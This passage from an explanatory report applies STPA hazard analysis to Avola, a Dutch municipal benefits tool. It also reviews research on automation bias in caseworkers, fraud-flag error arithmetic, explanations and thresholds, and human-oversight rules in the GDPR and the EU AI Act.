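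Analysts get the first constraint by reversing the hazard. The municipality must decide each claim on facts that match the household's circumstances. The second constraint is that if the municipality fails to do this, it must detect and correct the wrong decision in time. Neither constraint prescribes a solution. Leveson and Thomas warn that naming one this early can make people overlook better ones.

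### Step 2: the safety control structure

The second step requires knowing who does what, and it produces a diagram in which arrows stand for commands and feedback. An arrow means only that a channel exists. Later steps examine whether people obey the commands and whether the feedback arrives.

Analysts can derive much of the diagram from responsibilities. In the airliner, the brake computer has to pulse the brakes when the wheels skid, so it needs feedback on wheel speed to detect a skid. A caseworker who has to catch a wrong recommendation from Avola must likewise know which facts the recommendation depends on and whether they are still true, so something has to show the caseworker those facts and how old they are.

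Several municipalities use Avola, and de Troya and colleagues do not name the one they studied. Rotterdam's public description of the tool, in the Algorithm Register's *Rights of Rotterdam residents*, gives an idea of the feedback a caseworker might get. Avola produces a report that gives its advice, shows how it applied the law to the data, and identifies which data were decisive. The description does not mention the age of the data.

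Each group in the workshops added different things to the map:

- **Municipal officials** added the politicians. The aldermen, who form the municipality's executive, commissioned both Avola and the register. They receive the results of risk assessments and use them to approve or reject a system before it goes into use. Above them the officials placed the city council, the interior ministry and both houses of parliament.
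- **Civil society advisers** added routes for complaints, including the data protection authority and the civil courts. They asked who had taken part in the risk assessments and whether those assessments still applied to the current version of the software. They also wanted to know which body Bizzomate had to answer to.
- **Ombudsman researchers** added the least, partly because they doubted that maps of systems suited their work. Their additions were counsellors and youth support organisations to which citizens can turn.

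The merged map covers more than any one group knew, which is a good reason to involve outsiders. It also reflects the researchers' judgement about what belonged together, because they did the merging.

Analysts have to decide which bodies the map includes and who controls whom. Leveson and Thomas consider mistakes about who controls whom fairly harmless. If analysts draw a command as feedback, they will overlook it in step 3, but they will find the same problem in step 4, when they look for missing feedback. Leaving out a controller seems more serious, since no later step covers bodies that are not on the map.

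A finished diagram sometimes reveals a flaw at once, such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs to choose its commands well. The aldermen may be an example, because they approve Avola on the basis of assessments, and the rights assessment that de Troya and colleagues read contained no figures on how often the tool was wrong.

### Step 3: unsafe control actions

Analysts now ask when each command on the map would lead to a hazard. They write each answer in five parts: who acts, how the action goes wrong (the type), what the action is, the context, and the resulting hazard. For instance, the caseworker (who) gives (type) a refusal (action) when the household is entitled to the benefit (context), which leads to decisions based on wrong facts (hazard).

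Whether a refusal is unsafe depends mostly on the context, because a refusal can be correct for one household and harmful for another. The context must describe the real situation, not somebody's belief about it. "When the caseworker wrongly thinks the applicant has savings" is a cause of the unsafe control action, so it belongs in step 4.

De Troya and colleagues list nine types of unsafe control action and cite the manual for them, but the manual has four, which Leveson and Thomas call "provably complete". The intuition is that a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. The following table shows how all nine types fit into the four. Its illustrative examples concern a caseworker who awards a monthly benefit.

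| Type in the *STPA Handbook* | Types in the Avola study | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving the command leads to a hazard | Not provided when needed | The caseworker does not award the benefit to a household that is entitled to it. |
| Giving the command leads to a hazard | Provided when not needed; under the wrong conditions; to the wrong component; with the wrong magnitude; with incorrect parameters | The caseworker awards a couple two single people's benefits, and the municipality later reclaims the difference. |
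| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Provided at the wrong time; in the wrong order | The caseworker awards the benefit after the landlord has started eviction proceedings. |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | Applied for too long or not long enough | The caseworker ends the monthly payments while the household is still entitled to them. |

The longer list does little harm as a set of prompts, and a beginner may find "wrong magnitude" easier to use than a general question about commands that cause hazards. But it splits what is logically one type into five entries, so comparing two analyses by the number of types they cover would be misleading.

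The same event can also fall under different types depending on how it is worded. De Troya and colleagues explain the method with an official who fails to overturn a wrong recommendation, which is a missing action. In their table, the caseworker "approves" the recommendation, which is an action given in the wrong context. The choice of type makes no difference to the household, as long as the analyst records the event at least once.

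Some entries in the table are not actions. One is that the ombudsman is unable to respond to a citizen's complaint. In the manual's form, this could become "the ombudsman does not uphold a complaint when the refusal was wrong". This wording shows what the ombudsman should have done and in which cases, so an analyst can ask what information would have made that possible.

The most important judgement in this step is to ignore existing safeguards for the time being. STPA is a worst-case method, so Leveson and Thomas do not let analysts delete an unsafe control action just because a backup might catch it. An STPA therefore treats the caseworker as another controller who can act wrongly, whereas official descriptions of tools such as Avola present the caseworker as the protection against bad advice.

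### Step 4: loss scenarios

In the last step, analysts work backwards from the unsafe control actions to their causes. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four general reasons why a controller would act unsafely. It may break down, as when a computer loses power. Its way of deciding may be flawed, or may have become outdated as circumstances changed. It may receive an unsafe command from another controller. Or its process model may be wrong, because feedback was false, late, misread or never part of the design. Analysts also consider cases in which the controller acts correctly but its action has no effect, as when a caseworker approves a benefit and the payment system fails to pay it. None of the four Avola scenarios is of this kind.

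This step depends heavily on the analyst's experience and imagination. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a more formal approach, partly because new practitioners may get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. De Troya and colleagues instead wrote their scenarios as a continuous story, moving outwards from the caseworker to the courts. The next table gives their main entries, slightly shortened.

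| Scenario | Loss | System hazard | Sub-hazard | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Caseworker | Denial of benefits eligibility | Opaque decision logic | Automation bias makes the caseworker rely too much on Avola | The caseworker approves a wrong recommendation |
| B. Complaints | Deterioration of system performance | Failure to identify errors | The municipality does not learn from aggregated complaints | Nobody triggers a change request; the designer does not correct the model |
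| C. Ombudsman | Inability to contest a decision | Lack of sufficient information | The register lacks supporting documents, such as the rights assessment and error rates | The ombudsman cannot respond to a complaint |
| D. Public sphere | Deterioration of system performance | Failure to identify errors | The rights assessment reports no error metrics | Civil society organisations cannot contest Avola on technical grounds |

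**The caseworker approves a wrong recommendation.** In the hypothetical case mentioned earlier, Avola runs on outdated register data and the caseworker misses the error. A civil society adviser pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time, and a caseworker who departs from Avola's advice may have to write a justification for quality assurance staff to check. If agreeing requires no justification, it is the easier choice even for a caseworker with no particular faith in software. This is plausible, but it needed a caseworker's confirmation more than any other part of the analysis.

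**Nobody adds up the complaints.** When a refused applicant complains, the complaint goes to the caseworker who handled the case. According to the rights assessment, Avola also shares incident reports with Bizzomate, but the workshop participants could not tell whether these reports were about citizens' cases or were only technical logs. The municipality did not track error metrics. Suppose Avola applies one rule about student loans incorrectly, and 40 caseworkers each receive one complaint about it in a year. Each caseworker corrects one decision and regards the error as an oddity. Nobody requests a change to the software, so it makes the same mistake the following year, including for people who do not complain. De Troya and colleagues inferred this scenario from missing documentation and did not test it by examining a set of complaints.

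**The ombudsman lacks documentation.** A citizen who is unhappy with the outcome can go to the ombudsman, who may want to know how the contractor translated the law into rules. The municipality can hand over the rights assessment, which records that "legal tests" took place before Avola went into use but gives no detail of what they involved. The ombudsman can still examine how the municipality treated this citizen, but cannot tell from the assessment whether the rule itself is wrong.

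**Public actors lack evidence for court.** Ombudsmen or civil society organisations may eventually consider a civil case, perhaps against Avola's developer, and would need evidence of wrongdoing. The register shows only that the municipality carried out its assessments, and a freedom-of-information request would produce a document without error figures.

Even getting that document can take a long time. The Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom (2025) used a freedom-of-information request to ask the country's ten largest municipalities for the impact assessments of their algorithms, and eight missed the legal deadline for a decision. Bits of Freedom campaigns on these issues, but missed deadlines are easy to check, and the finding supports this scenario independently of the TU Delft group.

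Unlike the caseworker's scenario, the last three begin after the wrong decision and describe why nobody corrects it or prevents the next one. They concern the constraint from step 1 that the municipality must detect and correct a wrong decision. All three depend on the same missing information, so a record of errors is an obvious place to start.

### From a scenario to a safety constraint

The numbering in the study's table shows how the entries for the caseworker are connected. Loss L-1 is the denial of benefits eligibility. Hazard SH-1.1 is opaque decision logic, and sub-hazard SH-1.1.b is that automation bias leads the caseworker to rely too much on Avola. The unsafe control action, U-1.1.b.i, is that the caseworker approves an incorrect Avola recommendation.

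Analysts turn this into a constraint on the controller by reversing it: the caseworker must not approve a recommendation to refuse a benefit when the household is entitled to it. That is correct and almost useless as an instruction, since a caseworker who knew that the household was entitled would not need it. The loss scenario supplies what is missing. The recommendation was wrong because a fact was out of date, and the caseworker had no sign of this. A more useful constraint, which goes beyond what the study itself spells out, would be:

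*The caseworker must not approve a recommendation to refuse a benefit until the applicant, or a document less than a set number of days old, has confirmed every fact on which the refusal depends.*

Leveson and Thomas leave such numbers open in their examples, writing that braking must start within a number of seconds still to be determined. For the eligibility tool, people who know how quickly each register goes out of date should set the number. An address may be reliable for months, but the recorded income of someone with irregular shifts may be out of date within a week.

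The constraint also creates work for other controllers. Bizzomate has to make Avola's report show the date of each decisive fact. Managers have to give caseworkers time to make the calls. Quality assurance staff should check a sample of the cases where caseworkers agreed with Avola, because checking only the cases where they deviated from it will never find this error.

If a municipality refuses 2,000 claims a year and each confirmation takes 15 minutes, the constraint requires 500 hours of work a year, and some applicants will wait longer for an answer. STPA does not show whether the benefit justifies the extra work and delay. To judge that, the municipality would need to know how often outdated facts lead to wrong refusals.

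### What the public register leaves out

An algorithm register is a public list in which government bodies describe the software they use and the safeguards around it. According to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), the Dutch national register held 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 in July 2025, and 513 organisations had joined. Some, including the municipalities of Dordrecht and Maastricht, had published nothing. Participation was still voluntary in July 2025, as Gemeente Beuningen (2025) noted in its official gazette, so a citizen could not conclude from an empty page that a municipality used no algorithms.

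The register entry in the Avola study presents the caseworker's final say, the complaints channel and the completed assessments as safeguards. The analysis showed how each might fail. It also showed relationships missing from the entry, such as how the aldermen depend on assessments when they approve a system. De Troya and colleagues conclude that nobody could have identified the four scenarios from the register alone.

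Their most concrete finding concerns the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), a Dutch questionnaire that the municipality had completed for Avola. Asked which error metrics it uses to evaluate the algorithm, the municipality answered that errors do happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. Without a number, it is hard to see how anyone established that they were marginal. In their interview questions, the researchers also quote a statement in the assessment that proper tools for evaluating and auditing the algorithm were not available, and ask why the municipality put Avola into use anyway.

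De Troya and colleagues say the thin answers probably reflect a lack of expertise or resources, and they acknowledge that Bizzomate may test Avola more rigorously than the assessment shows. Organisations will soon have less freedom in this area. Gemeente.nu's *FRIA voor AI-systemen komt eraan* (2026) reports that an EU duty to assess how certain high-risk AI systems affect fundamental rights will apply from December 2027.

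The researchers identified the missing metrics by reading a document that the municipality had agreed to share, and an attentive auditor could have done the same without a control diagram. STPA let the researchers explain why the gap matters by connecting it to the complaints that nobody aggregates and the court case that nobody can bring. The study had no comparison group that reviewed the same documents in another way, so it cannot show how much STPA added to careful reading.

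If caseworkers do have to justify every departure from Avola's advice, the municipality could easily get a first estimate of the number of errors by counting the justifications, but this would cover only the errors that caseworkers caught. To estimate the ones they missed, someone would have to re-examine a random sample of approved recommendations.

Other register entries have similar gaps. Rotterdam's entry for Avola states that incorrect information is the only possible cause of incorrect advice, because the municipality checks the calculation rules systematically and accepts no errors in them. This leaves out two causes from step 4, a rule that misreads the law and a rule that was right until the law changed. The Algorithm Register's *Assess assistance application*, an entry from the Leiden region, uses almost the same words. Its risk management section is one sentence, which says that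 a staff member always checks the advice. That check is the only safeguard it names, and the first scenario starts with a mistake by the staff member who does the checking. Neither entry gives an error rate. The Algorithm Register's *Social Domain*, which covers another benefits tool that around 80 municipalities use, has an empty impact assessment field.

Government auditors found that such gaps are common. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) summarises two investigations by the Auditdienst Rijk, the central government's audit service. In one, the auditors reviewed 37 register entries from ten central government bodies. The impact assessment field was empty in two thirds of the entries, and outsiders could not follow a third of the entries. Where bodies had to weigh an algorithm's pros and cons, they listed almost only pros.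 Half of the bodies had no procedure for registering algorithms they had bought. That is a serious omission for municipalities too, since they often rely on suppliers.

In the other investigation, the auditors looked at eight central government organisations and found measurable indicators that matched the algorithm's purpose in only two cases. The sample was small and included no municipalities. Still, the auditors worked independently of the TU Delft researchers, and their findings suggest that the missing error metrics for Avola were not just one municipality's oversight.

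### PHASE, a version for AI developers

The manual's examples come mostly from engineering, and a team that builds machine-learning models may struggle to relate them to its own work. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) therefore presents a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) for people without training in system safety. Dobbe leads the TU Delft group, so the paper is not an independent endorsement of STPA.

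They tried the method on three systems: a linear regression model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning system that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The four steps stayed the same. The main changes concern what analysts look for in each:

- **Losses** include sociotechnical harms, such as a loss of privacy or diversity, alongside injury and poor performance. Analysts draw on published lists of algorithmic harms and on the people affected, because there is less agreement about what counts as harm from AI than about what counts as a plane crash.
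- **System boundaries** cover development as well as use. For the sepsis model, the researchers drew separate control diagrams for collecting the data, building the model and using it in the hospital. Developers control the data and the design of a model but not what it learns, which limits how useful a boundary around the model alone can be.
- **Unsafe control actions** fall into three groups by origin: a malfunctioning controller, a poor design decision or misuse, and bad communication between teams. This grouping can be used alongside the manual's four types, which describe how an action goes wrong and not where it comes from.

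In several cases, the loss scenarios pointed to missing feedback between teams. Model developers often work with a dataset that another group collected, and have no way to report problems to that group. Similarly, when a municipality buys a risk score, its caseworkers could notice errors that the people who maintain the training data never hear about.

PHASE keeps some weaknesses of STPA. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that commands and feedback capture collaboration and social influence poorly, and that the analyst's values shape the result. They also warn that a company could use a badly done analysis to justify an unsafe design. There is little evidence that outsiders can use the guideline. Four graduate students tested an early draft, and their comments led to clearer wording. This work has not yet shown that developers who use PHASE find or fix more hazards than developers who use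 the original manual.

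## Interventions when a single case is decided

At the operational level, an official has one file, the software's output and limited time. The official can still review the output, override it, consult a colleague or check the data. How much these steps protect citizens depends on how many of the software's flags are wrong, which is easy to underestimate.

Suppose a benefits agency runs a fraud-detection tool on 10,000 cases, of which 2 per cent, or 200, are fraudulent. The tool flags 80 per cent of the fraudulent cases (160) and 10 per cent of the other 9,800 (980). Its supplier could truthfully advertise that it is right about almost 90 per cent of all cases. Yet of the 1,140 people it flags, only 160, or 14 per cent, have committed fraud. Honest recipients are so numerous that a modest error rate among them produces most of the flags.

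The agency asks caseworkers to review every flag. If they clear 60 per cent of the 980 false flags, the agency still wrongly pursues 392 people. If automation bias cuts that share to 20 per cent, the number rises to 784. Even if reviewers clear 60 per cent of the false flags and never clear a real fraudster, 71 per cent of the people they send on for investigation are innocent.

### Human review

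Review works if the reviewer can tell a good flag from a bad one. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar ability in 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims. They answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance. A control group of 31 worked unaided and got 49 per cent right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers had chosen in advance which suggestions would be wrong.

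On questions where the chatbot sometimes gave a wrong suggestion, unaided caseworkers were right 38 per cent of the time. Seeing a wrong suggestion lowered that by 18 percentage points. On the easiest questions, wrong suggestions cut accuracy by about two thirds, so many caseworkers evidently gave up answers they would have found alone. Caseworkers also underused good advice, answering only 65 per cent of the hard questions correctly with a chatbot that was always right. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04), and they agreed with good and bad chatbots about equally often.

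Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found something similar among about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions. The professionals followed the AI's advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not it was biased. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. These were private-sector decisions, but the pattern matters for any office, because a reviewer who agrees at the same rate whether the advice is good or bad does not filter out errors. In the example, clearing 30 per cent of flags at random would leave 686 innocent people and 112 fraudsters flagged. The agency would pursue fewer people, but only 14 per cent of them would have committed fraud, the same share as before.

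By contrast, a study in a working government office found that risk scores had little detectable effect on decisions. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decided which of 207 reports of child maltreatment to investigate. A randomly chosen subset of the reports went to teams that could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would be removed from home within two years. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, and no significant association between scores and decisions. Caseworkers tended to dismiss scores in the middle of the range, and one called them "useless". They never questioned a score that matched their own judgment, but they usually explained away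 one that conflicted with it, for example by saying that the software had no information about the injury in the current report.

The county's procedure may explain some of the difference. Teams had to discuss a report and reach an assessment before they opened the score, while the Los Angeles caseworkers saw the suggestion with the question. A benefits office could copy this order at little cost. The comparison is rough, since the tasks and tools differed and the Colorado teams knew that cameras were recording them. The teams' resistance to the score also does not show that they reviewed cases well, because Eiermann and colleagues did not measure whether the decisions were correct. The teams may have rejected useful warnings along with poor ones.

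Predictions can also change what officials do without much changing what they believe. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses a field experiment from 2013–14 in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, with 86 employment caseworkers and 3,183 job seekers. For a random half of the job seekers, caseworkers saw a prediction of how long the person would stay unemployed. The caseworkers' own forecasts moved only slightly. But they became more likely to arrange an early second meeting with people predicted to find work quickly, although the employment service wanted them to help people at risk of long unemployment.

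Arni and Körtner suggest that caseworkers feared blame if an apparently easy case went badly. The results fit this explanation, although the experiment did not test it directly. The algorithm also predicted poorly, explaining less than 1 per cent of the variation in actual unemployment, against 3.3 per cent for the caseworkers' own forecasts. The caseworkers therefore had good reason to give it little weight.

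Earlier research cast doubt on the idea that officials simply defer to machines. *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (2021) found no automation bias in three studies, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. It also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice that matches one's existing beliefs about a group of people, and found it among ordinary citizens but not among the civil servants. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Just Like I Thought*, concluded that police officers did not trust AI blindly but followed recommendations that confirmed their own judgement. Human review of this kind offers little protection when the caseworker and the software wrongly suspect the same citizen.

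Laboratory studies may overstate automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four that did not find it used professionals on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine that did used online crowd workers with no stake in the result. The Los Angeles experiment is an important exception, because wrong advice misled its participants even though they were professionals. An office therefore has to measure the figure for its own reviewers rather than assume either 60 or 20 per cent.

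### Override, written reasons and a second reviewer

Human review protects people only if the reviewer can reject the AI system's output, and rejecting it may take more work than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked through suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

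Requiring reviewers to give written reasons when they override the machine's output, as Avola's users may have to, adds to that effort. The requirement is meant to deter careless overrides and record the machine's suspected errors. In the example, however, if each justification takes ten minutes, careful reviewers who clear 588 false flags spend 98 hours writing, while reviewers who agree with every flag spend none. A fairer rule would require reasons for every decision that harms the citizen, whatever the software recommended, and would not accept the score itself as a reason. Hurried caseworkers may still paste in a standard sentence.

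Fear of blame also discourages overrides. One team in Douglas County had decided not to investigate a case and worried that a supervisor would reverse the decision "because of the score". Arni and Körtner cite a 2023 study by Albright, who found that judges followed an algorithm's bail recommendations because this shielded them from blame if a defendant reoffended. If managers use the record of overrides to judge individual caseworkers, they will probably get fewer overrides and learn less about the tool.

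A second reviewer helps most when the two judgements are independent. Suppose a second caseworker checks the 392 false flags that survived the first careful review. If they also clear 60 per cent, 157 remain. If they have already seen the score and the first reviewer's conclusion, and clear only 20 per cent, 314 remain. Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023), in *'Team-in-the-loop'*, argue that public-sector oversight is often the work of teams, and use research on hospitals to show that junior doctors may hesitate to share opinions, or even relevant facts, with senior ones. The second reviewer should therefore record a view before seeing the first reviewer's conclusion, and should not report to the first reviewer.

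Experts whom de Vries (2024) interviewed for *Techno-Optimism and Its Impact on Repetitive Civil Servant Decision Making* also mentioned collaboration between colleagues as a safeguard. The thesis, which Dobbe supervised at TU Delft, examined AI that would route applications for social support in The Hague. De Vries judged the existing safety measures inadequate, and ended the case study early because the tool did not match the municipality's needs at the time.

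### Explanations

An explanation should help the reviewer see why the software flagged someone. A caseworker who learns that a score is based on missed appointments, and knows that the person was in hospital, can discount the score. In their Rotterdam study, Buszydlik and colleagues assumed the best case, in which explanations are faithful to the model and people understand them.

Even then, explanations could have reduced only two of the five hazards: officials misreading the model's output, and citizens struggling to complain about it. They could have done little about poor input data, the city's failure to tell people that a model had selected them, or repeated investigations of people already cleared.

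The explanations would have had limits even for officials. The model used 315 features, which form 49,455 pairs, so nobody could have inspected all the ways two features might combine to disadvantage a group. For citizens, researchers often recommend counterfactual explanations, which list the changes to a person's data that would have led to a different result. When applied to this model, one standard method produced lists of up to 70 changes. A shorter list of useful actions, such as attending appointments, might help people lower their scores and encourage them to complain. But the most important feature was age, which nobody can change, and advice on lowering a score does not show whether the suspicion was justified.

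The result of two hazards out of five depends on how the researchers divided up the problem, so it does not carry over to other systems. But in any system, explaining a model's logic cannot repair a fault outside the model. An explanation can also do harm if it sounds reasonable but misrepresents the model, because it gives the reviewer a false reason to trust the flag.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from an experiment on parole decisions. It measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations, which is imprecise because agreeing with a correct recommendation isn't a mistake. An office that wants to know whether explanations help should separately count how often its caseworkers accept wrong recommendations.

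### Data checks, thresholds and automatic stops

An agency can also reduce the number of bad flags before anyone reviews them by checking the input data and holding back files with missing, outdated or contradictory facts. This check cannot catch facts that are accurate but should not count. For example, the 50 most important features of the Rotterdam model included several that an advisory commission's criteria would rule out for profiling. The check also cannot add information that the software never receives. The Douglas County tool used 460 predictors from historical records but nothing from the report that the team was discussing.

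The threshold is the score above which the tool flags a case. Suppose the agency raises it, so that the tool flags 50 per cent of fraudulent cases and 2 per cent of the others. Of the 296 people it flags, 100 (34 per cent) have committed fraud. The table shows how many innocent people the agency would pursue after review.

| Threshold | False flags | Innocent people pursued if reviewers clear 60% | Innocent people pursued if reviewers clear 20% |
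|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 980 | 392 | 784 |
| Raised | 196 | 78 | 157 |

With the raised threshold, even biased reviewers pursue fewer innocent people than careful reviewers do with the original one, but the tool misses 100 fraudulent cases instead of 40. Setting a threshold to fill investigators' time is a mistake, because the tool will then produce the required number of flags however many are false. In Rotterdam, the responsible alderman and the department agreed on the number of people the model would nominate for re-examination.

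Buszydlik and colleagues also considered a stricter threshold for people whom an earlier investigation had cleared. They preferred a simpler remedy: the officials who filter the flags look at how often the city has already investigated someone. Officials can apply that rule and citizens can understand it without knowing anything about the model.

An automatic stop halts a process when a condition fails, without waiting for anyone to notice. Its value depends on what happens by default. If software ends benefits unless a caseworker vetoes it, an overworked office will harm people by falling behind. If the software instead drops any flag that nobody has reviewed within 30 days, falling behind protects them. If caseworkers review only 600 of the 1,140 flags in time, the other 540 lapse. About 76 of those people have committed fraud and keep their money for now, while the other 464 are innocent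 and no longer under suspicion.

Managers who dislike lapsed flags may press caseworkers to confirm them quickly, which would defeat the purpose. New applicants pose a harder problem because leaving things as they are means they have no income. A stop in their favour would have to start a provisional payment that some of them would later have to repay. The argument for such stops comes from engineering practice, and an agency should try one on a small scale before relying on it.

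### When the tool writes text

Caseworkers can see that a risk score comes from software, and they can still compare it with the file. A language model's summary, however, may be read instead of the file. If it leaves out a letter about a lost job, nothing on the screen shows the gap, and the caseworker can find it only by doing the reading that the summary was supposed to save. An official who has to write the reasons for a refusal may notice that the refusal is unjustified, but an AI assistant that drafts decisions can produce fluent reasons for a refusal that nobody has thought through.

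Colorado's labour department tried AI for a narrower task, drafting follow-up questions to claimants and employers about why someone left a job. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built the assistant and describe the trial in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*. Eight adjudicators, the officials who decide unemployment claims, worked on past claims with and without it in alternating weeks and produced 788 drafts. All eight called the assistant useful, but it saved an average of only four seconds per draft, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Quality reviewers who did not know which drafts were assisted showed no clear preference for them. But the two adjudicators who said the assistant often suggested topics they would have missed wrote better drafts with it.

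The trial also shows how easily an agency could wrongly conclude that the assistant worked if it compared the assistant only with past practice, or only asked its staff. In 54 per cent of comparisons, reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions that officials had originally sent, and in 31 per cent they preferred the original questions. But they also preferred the drafts that the trial's adjudicators wrote without AI to the original questions, by 56 per cent to 26. The adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, or may have taken more care because they had no backlog and knew that someone was evaluating them. The model was small because it had to run inside the agency's secure systems, and a stronger one might do better.

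Drafting questions is a relatively safe task for an AI assistant, because the claimant can answer them before anyone decides the case. Answering questions about eligibility is riskier. The Los Angeles chatbot that inspired the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues answered 85 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76 per cent of a sample of the same questions in open form. In the experiment, caseworkers spent about as long on each question with suggestions (37 seconds) as without (38 seconds), so reading the suggestions must have taken time away from their own reasoning.

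Chatbot suggestions that were 80 to 93 per cent accurate raised caseworkers' accuracy by 24 percentage points, and banning chatbots would lose that gain. Gosciak and colleagues propose that chatbots quote the relevant policy word for word, so that caseworkers can check it, and that offices consider not using chatbots for the most consequential questions. They had not yet tested whether quotations improve accuracy.

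Outside experiments, caseworkers' use of AI assistants is uneven. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that caseworkers' use of a chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. Shorey (2025), in *AI and Government Workers*, warns that tools for summarising and transcribing can add to officials' workload. The Joint Research Centre (2026) drew on 31 interviews in eight European administrations and found that civil servants often try out commercial tools outside official channels. If caseworkers use an assistant without their agency's knowledge, the agency cannot check or limit it.

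### Human oversight in European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A fraud score that caseworkers almost always follow might therefore also fall under Article 22.

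Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include many of the systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. As AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, explains, organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A rule engine whose rules people wrote entirely by hand may fall outside the Act's definition of AI, which would leave its users without these guarantees.

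Of the four conditions for effective control, Article 14 best meets the action condition, because it requires both the technical means and the authority to override. It also addresses the model condition, but awareness of automation bias may not be enough. The Los Angeles caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones, and a general warning would not have shown them which suggestions were wrong.

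Article 14 only partly covers observability. It requires that overseers be able to monitor the system, but it does not require anyone to tell a caseworker how earlier cases ended. Without that information, the caseworker cannot learn which kinds of flag tend to be false. On the goal condition, the Act defines the purpose of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but it sets no limit on how many wrongful investigations are acceptable.

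TechDispatch (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists wrong assumptions about human overseers, including that they know what to do, are able to do it and have "fitting intentions". Article 14 covers overseers' knowledge and ability more fully than their intentions.

Article 22 of the GDPR requires less. European data protection authorities say that token involvement does not count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. These requirements cover the action condition and part of the model condition, but set no standard for how well the reviewer must perform. In the example, the agency would probably comply whether its reviewers cleared 588 or 196 of the false flags.

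## Interventions in how an agency designs, staffs and monitors its systems

Managers, the developers who build a system and the buyers who choose a supplier decide how many flags a caseworker should review in a day and how caseworkers should learn which flags were false. European law does not specify either. These people rarely see an individual file, but they largely determine whether the caseworker meets the four conditions for control. The table gives the main condition that each of their instruments serves and illustrates each instrument with a fraud-risk score.

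| What the agency controls | Main condition served | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Goal | Managers set a limit on wrongful investigations. |
| Procurement | Model | The contract obliges the supplier to disclose what drives the score. |
| Testing | Model | Caseworkers learn how often the tool wrongly flagged people in past cases. |
| Training | Model | Caseworkers practise on files with known errors. |
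| Caseload | Action | Caseworkers have time to ring the citizen before confirming a flag. |
| Monitoring | Observability | Caseworkers hear how their earlier cases ended. |
| Change management | Model | Caseworkers learn what a new version does differently before it goes live. |
| Incident reporting | Observability | One caseworker's report of a faulty data field reaches the others. |

### Twelve Dutch professionals on the risks

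Delfos and colleagues held eleven interviews with twelve people at ten Dutch public organisations. The interviews provide a baseline for how agencies handled these matters by October 2023, when they submitted their paper. Six interviewees were data scientists or managers at organisations that used machine learning, and the other six worked for agencies that supervise its use.

The researchers then coded the transcripts, meaning that they attached labels to passages in order to compare them. They took their starting labels from system safety, in five groups: institutional factors, technical factors, mitigation strategies, control conditions and accidents. The first round of coding brought the list to 41 labels and 128 quotations. After a second person had coded the material, the list grew to 51 labels, and another pass through all the transcripts produced 328 quotations. The researchers checked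 these again, looked for labels to merge and grouped the result into five categories of perceived risk:

- Organisational complexity: several public bodies and private suppliers share a process, so it is hard to tell who answers for a mistake. People who know that others are also responsible may assume that "it will probably be all right".
- An underdeveloped safety culture: staff fear criticism, and the government expects savings without the necessary investment. One manager said that organisations do "not get past a hobbyist level".
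- A lack of knowledge: consultants take their expertise with them when they leave, and one data scientist said managers wanted to "brag about who spends most on AI".
- Poor data and algorithm quality: one interviewee knew of a model that an organisation used despite very low accuracy. Another doubted that the technical details were often what went wrong.
- System complexity: hardly anyone understands the whole process, and one model's wrong output can become another model's input.

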